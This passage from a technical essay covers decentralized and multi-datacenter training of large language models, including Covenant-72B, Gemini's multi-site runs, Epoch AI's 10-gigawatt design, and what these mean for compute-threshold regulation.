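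*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained this way. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes took part and that generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be unrelated to decentralization. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

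### Consilience, Covenant and Orion

The largest finished run over the internet appears to be Covenant-72B, which the startup Covenant AI released in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained its 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8e23 FLOP. They used SparseLoCo, a combination of DiLoCo's infrequent synchronization with DeMo-style selection. After H = 30 steps, each replica computes its total change, Δ, and adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds, e:

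sent = Q(top-k(β × e + Δ))

e_new = β × e + Δ − sent

Here top-k keeps the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, and Q rounds each one kept to 2 bits. Each number's position takes another 12 bits, for a total of 14 bits per number sent. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than a full 32-bit exchange.

The replicas trained for 20 minutes at a time and took 70 seconds to synchronize, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. The paper gives a download limit of 500 Mbit/s, but each update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them in 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gbit/s. The numbers roughly fit if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. The total would then be 4 Gbit/s, far more than a home connection provides.

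Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and the Bittensor blockchain network paid them for useful work. To catch cheats, a validator measured how much each submission reduced the model's loss. It penalized participants whose updates helped more on random data than on their assigned data. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 17 in each round.

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B under the same conditions as other models, including Consilience 40B, which Nous trained with DeMo, and three centrally trained models. The FLOP figures below use the same rule as before.

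| Model | Training | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 1T | 6e22 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Centralized | 2T | 8e22 | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 1.2T | 2.9e23 | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1T | 4.8e23 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Centralized | 1.4T | 5.5e23 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Centralized | 2T | 8.4e23 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

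Covenant-72B roughly matched K2 and Llama 2 70B with less compute. But training data has improved since Llama 2 came out in 2023, so this doesn't rule out that SparseLoCo hurts performance. *ImportAI 449* (2026) said the model would have been pleasing in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

Consilience's MMLU score is no better than guessing among four answers, and INTELLECT-1 beat it on both tests with about a fifth of the compute. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* described the run as proof that training at this scale works over the internet, and the company moved on to smaller experiments and fine-tuning. The run proved that the system could keep training for a trillion tokens, but it didn't prove that the system could produce a good model.

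Orion-100B, a 2026 run by the startup Macrocosmos, had more parameters than Covenant-72B but was only a test of the system. It stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, about 7e20 FLOP. The run split the model into 16 stages on single A100 GPUs in five US data centers. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that it trained about 65% as fast as GPUs in one place would have, not counting the 18% of the time it spent synchronizing. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans to train a far larger model on the network that had produced Covenant-72B.

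### How far behind the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training a frontier model over the internet was probably technically feasible, but that decentralized projects were unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. The largest decentralized runs had used 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

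The technical argument starts from INTELLECT-1, which reduced communication using only DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Sending 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter as many, would allow a model eight times larger, and so about 64 times the compute. Exchanging updates while computation continues, as Streaming DiLoCo does, might allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together these changes would allow about 1.5e25 FLOP, which is 30 times less than Grok 4, so reaching the frontier would require reducing communication further. Covenant-72B has already achieved some of this with SparseLoCo, which sends less than a quarter as many bits per parameter as Epoch assumed. No one has yet tested how much quality is lost with thousands of replicas.

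To estimate how much compute a decentralized training network could attract, Epoch looked at two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43e18 FLOP per second, which would deliver about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data center capacity, which could support a training run of 3e27 FLOP. From these precedents, Epoch thinks decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years.

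So far, runs in 2026 have fallen short of the 20-fold trend, which implies a run of about 1e25 FLOP by the end of the year, about 25 times the compute of Covenant-72B. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the largest run grew eightfold in 16 months, or about five times a year, the same rate that Epoch gives for the frontier. At that rate the gap would never close, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend. A single donor can also support a larger run than these networks have managed. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a gift from Jensen Huang's foundation is supporting the training of an open model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. That takes about 2.5e24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

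Developers of decentralized systems dispute the doubts about scale. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, argues that paid networks shouldn't be compared with volunteer ones, because people contribute far more when they are paid. Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, which Long estimated was about 100 times as much as the largest centrally controlled pools of computing. The incentive argument is reasonable, but comparing electricity use overstates how much AI computing payments could attract. Mining machines can't train models, and AI chips cost far more per watt, so Epoch's comparison by cost gives only one gigawatt.

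Cruz blames the small number of participants on data parallelism. Joining Covenant's run required eight B200 GPUs, at about $50 an hour, while joining Orion's took a single A100, at $1.25 an hour. A full Orion replica cost $20 an hour. Orion was cheaper to join but apparently no cheaper to train, since the speeds the two projects report imply roughly 3e17 FLOP per dollar for both.

### Rules that depend on large data centers

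Many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can find the data centers where frontier training happens. Some rules also apply only above a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. Covenant-72B was trained with one-twentieth of that compute, but a network the size of Folding@home at its peak could exceed the threshold in 100 days.

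A developer could also use these methods to hide a large run by splitting it into smaller jobs at different cloud providers, so that no provider sees enough to report. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". Providers might notice the jobs exchanging data, but INTELLECT-1's servers communicated only once every 38 minutes, and the developer could make the pattern less regular to avoid detection. Catching this would require providers to share information about their customers.

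Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think the danger is overstated for now. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they point out that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, no matter how many buildings it is spread across. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases. The slow growth of internet training in 2026 supports this view. So does the hardware used to train Covenant-72B, because people don't keep servers with eight B200s at home. Reinforcement learning could weaken the argument, because it works on smaller, more loosely connected sites.

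Stopping a run could be harder than finding it, because a fully decentralized network would have no company in charge and no single shutdown that would end training. Pluralis also designs its system so that no participant holds the complete model. But Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network was fully decentralized yet, and the 2026 runs still had central points of control. A validator chose which updates went into Covenant-72B, and a single gatekeeper program had to approve every new machine in Pluralis's public run.

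## Training across a company's data centers, and what happens to the ceilings

The dozen or so companies with enough chips for a frontier run can lay or lease dedicated fiber between their sites instead of relying on the public internet. This lets them keep ordinary data parallelism and synchronize at every step. Google was already doing this in 2023.

### Google's Gemini runs

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model in its first Gemini family, on TPUv4 chips in several data centers. It had trained its previous flagship, PaLM-2, in a single data center. *Gemini* (2023) describes "SuperPods" of 4,096 chips. Google split the model across the chips in each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods, so only gradients had to travel between data centers. The software scheduled these exchanges in advance to overlap with computation as much as possible. Google's network was fast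 enough for this without DiLoCo or compressed updates.

Having several replicas also helped with failures. In earlier runs, Google periodically saved the model to storage and reloaded it when a machine broke. For Gemini, Google kept copies of the model's state in memory and recovered directly from an intact replica. Goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, rose from 85% to 97%, even though the cluster was much larger.

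According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google used the same approach with newer chips, running synchronous data parallelism over several 8,960-chip pods of TPUv5p in multiple data centers. Hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected group of chips and carried on at about 97% of full speed, so an interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

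The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to regrouping after failures, and the other half to rare cases in which regrouping didn't work. Around 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats, so new steps took up about 89% of the run. None of the lost time is attributed to waiting for other data centers, though steps slowed by the network might still count as computing.

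This is stronger evidence than any of the internet runs, because Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 were frontier models when they came out. But it provides little information about distance. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that Gemini Ultra trained at multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each, but that Google doesn't disclose how many locations it used. The Gemini 2.5 report doesn't give the number of sites or the distances between them. The description of the buildings as "nearby" is Epoch AI's, not Google's.

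Later models are less well documented. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* confirms that Google used TPUs and mentions that training can run across multiple devices, which could be in one building or several.

### Tests over longer distances, and announced clusters

In 2025, Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a 340-billion-parameter model, first on 3,072 GPUs in one data center and then on about 1,500 in each of two data centers roughly 1,000 km apart. Nvidia reported that the split run processed data at over 96% of the single-site speed. The result is plausible because light needs only 5 milliseconds to cover that distance in fiber, but the cluster was small, with about a fifth as many GPUs as Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B.

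In November 2026, the company Core Automation did a run across clusters that were much farther apart, at 9,000 miles (about 14,500 km), and connected by a much slower link, at 25 Gbit/s. A signal takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber, but the low bandwidth is the bigger obstacle. For the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, computing a step would take 0.8 seconds and sending the gradients over such a link would take 6.4 seconds, so ordinary data parallelism would leave the chips idle most of the time.

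Companies have announced far larger systems than these. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) reports that Google's new Virgo network can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites. The speed it gives for a 9,600-chip pod implies a peak of about 1.3e22 FLOP per second for a million chips. Microsoft also plans to link large data centers in different regions for training, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to use multiple gigawatts. Both announcements describe what the networks should make possible, not completed training runs at that scale.

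### Epoch's 10-gigawatt design

The main reason to spread out a training run is electricity. Epoch AI projects that training clusters could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt, but five would "take some work".

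In 2025, Epoch worked out how a company could split a 10-gigawatt cluster across 23 sites connected by a 4,800 km fiber network. Each site would be in the eastern half of the United States, near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Many such plants run only when demand peaks. The one with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, generates about 2% of what it could in a year.

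Together, the data centers would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. Using 30% of their arithmetic capacity, the GPUs could complete a run of 5e28 FLOP, 100 times the compute of Grok 4, in about 100 days. Epoch imagines a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

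At each step, every site would compute gradients for its share of the batch and then exchange them with the other sites around a ring. Epoch allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. Even if none of it overlapped with computation, it would lengthen the run by at most 5%, or five days.

The exchange involves two kinds of delay:

- **Propagation:** light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fiber. The switches at all 23 sites add less than a millisecond in total.
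- **Transmission:** at 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits). Sending them over links of 6 Pbit/s takes about 0.19 seconds.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, just within the limit. However, 6 Pbit/s is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It is also about 100 times the capacity of a 57.6 Tbit/s link that Internet2, a research network operator, recently completed between two data centers 300 km apart. That link is among the fastest dedicated connections for AI research. StorageReview describes a commercial project that joins two GPU clusters 52 miles (84 km) apart.

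The network would still be cheap compared with everything else. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion.

The extrapolated batch size is the least certain number in the design. With DeepSeek-V3's batch size of 63 million tokens, the same run would need about 32 million steps, each with only 0.27 seconds of computing. A 220-millisecond exchange after every step would make training take about 80% longer, unless the developer overlapped the exchanges with computing or bought more bandwidth.

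DiLoCo could help in that case, and it would also reduce the bandwidth needed for Epoch's original design. If the sites synchronized every 100 steps and sent 4 bits per parameter during the 480 seconds in between, they would need about 0.6 Tbit/s, a ten-thousandth of Epoch's figure and about a hundredth of the Internet2 link.

But a company that can lay the fiber has little financial reason to use DiLoCo. The whole network costs less than 0.2% as much as the data centers and servers. If DiLoCo needed 1% more compute to produce an equally good model, the extra hardware would cost about $2.4 billion, six times as much as the network. Epoch estimated, based on much smaller models, that DiLoCo with eight replicas would need 50% more compute. DiLoCo is more attractive when a company can't get enough fiber in time, or when failures are so frequent that waiting for every site wastes a lot of computing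 time.

### Why companies may still prefer one campus

*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) argued that synchronous training at a single site was close to its limit because of power, permits and construction times. Companies have nevertheless kept planning and building very large clusters. The developer Crusoe designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that can expand to 10 gigawatts, and *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's gigawatt-scale cluster.

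Epoch AI gives several reasons why a company would choose a single campus if it could. Long links can fail, and running many sites makes it harder to schedule work, save checkpoints and keep the sites synchronized. Each site needs its own permits, workers and materials, and fiber that crosses state lines needs more permits. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites and might be the only place to run a future method that needs much more communication.

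The arguments for spreading training across sites are mostly about the grid. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than expected, since several smaller customers would be easier to replace. Even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. By contrast, one study that Epoch cites found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for data centers if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year.

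Epoch expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to prefer networks of sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts. It concludes that power is unlikely to slow AI scaling much. That seems reasonable on engineering grounds, but the design shows only that the power plants and fiber could support such a run. Epoch doubts that these particular plants would be ready to supply so much power, and a company would still have to get 23 sites approved and built at about the same time.

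### The efficiency ceiling

Epoch AI's design exceeds the efficiency ceiling but doesn't disprove it, because Epoch AI assumed that the problem behind the ceiling was already solved. That problem is splitting the work inside a site into pieces too small to keep the chips busy.

The larger batch makes the assumption more believable. Dividing a batch of 4 million tokens among 3.7 million GPUs gives about one token per GPU, while a batch of 1.1 billion gives about 300, although the GPUs also split the model, so none would process 300 tokens by itself. Since the ceiling rises with the square of the batch size, a batch 275 times larger would raise it about 75,000-fold if nothing else changed. That number is too rough to rely on, because the formula is for dense models and the extrapolated batch size might not work, but it suggests that batch size matters far more than the number of sites.

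DiLoCo does not solve the problem of splitting work into small pieces, because with the same total batch and number of chips, each chip gets the same amount of work whether the replicas synchronize every step or every 100 steps. Synchronizing less often reduces traffic between replicas, which helps if that traffic is the bottleneck, but it does not reduce traffic within a replica or between a chip and its own memory.

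### The latency wall

Epoch AI's claim that runs beyond 2e31 FLOP are impossible in three months applies only if developers "do not compromise the logical integrity of stochastic gradient descent". DiLoCo does compromise it, since the replicas have different parameters most of the time, so it could in principle allow larger runs.

The following calculation uses Epoch's formula and original inputs, which give a delay of 4.3 milliseconds inside each step, but the calculation is not Epoch's. The table shows what happens if distant sites also have to complete a 24-millisecond exchange, with no overlap.

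| Exchange between sites | Average delay per step | Largest three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 ms | 1.6e31 FLOP (Epoch rounds to 2e31) |
| Every step | 28.3 ms | 4e29 FLOP |
| Every 100 steps | 4.6 ms | 1.4e31 FLOP |

Exchanging data at every step makes each step 6.6 times longer. This limits the model to about 55 trillion parameters instead of 360 trillion, and because compute grows with the square of model size, the compute of the largest run falls by a factor of 43. Synchronizing every 100 steps recovers almost all of the loss. Synchronizing less often, or overlapping the exchange with computation, could recover the rest.

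None of these changes can take the run past the original limit, because each replica must still compute its layers in order at every inner step. The calculation also leaves out bandwidth. Sending 360 trillion parameters at 4 bits each every 100 steps would require about 3 Pbit/s, because 100 steps would last less than half a second.

Raising the wall requires fewer sequential steps or less delay in each one. DiLoCo might reduce the number of steps, since it works well with larger batches. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, the best batch size at 2.4 billion parameters is roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times larger for DiLoCo than for data parallelism. If the same ratio held at the scale of the wall, the wall would rise by a factor of about 6 to 12, to between 1e32 and 2e32 FLOP. The efficiency ceiling would rise by the same factor.

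There are good reasons to doubt that ratio. A 360-trillion-parameter model is 150,000 times larger than a 2.4-billion-parameter one, and no one has published a comparable measurement at frontier scale. The best batch size in a set of experiments also differs from the critical batch size, so data parallelism might be able to use larger batches too, with only a small loss. Using more replicas to process a larger batch could also lower quality, since DiLoCo tends to do worse as replicas are added.

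Larger batches in ordinary training could matter much more. With batches of 4 million tokens, Epoch's 10-gigawatt design would need 500 million steps in 100 days, or one every 17 milliseconds. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel through the network, so synchronizing at every step would be impossible. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, that delay would take up only 0.5% of each step.

Lower latency would also help, since halving the delay in each step would allow a run four times larger. Latency has improved slowly in the past, but Vahdat and Lohmeyer report that a new part of Google's TPU 8i chip cuts on-chip latency up to fivefold when chips combine their results. If a training chip cut the full 9-microsecond delay fivefold, the wall would rise 25-fold, to about 4e32 FLOP. So far the improvement covers only part of that delay, and Google built the TPU 8i for reinforcement learning and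 running finished models. Its chip for large training runs is the TPU 8t.
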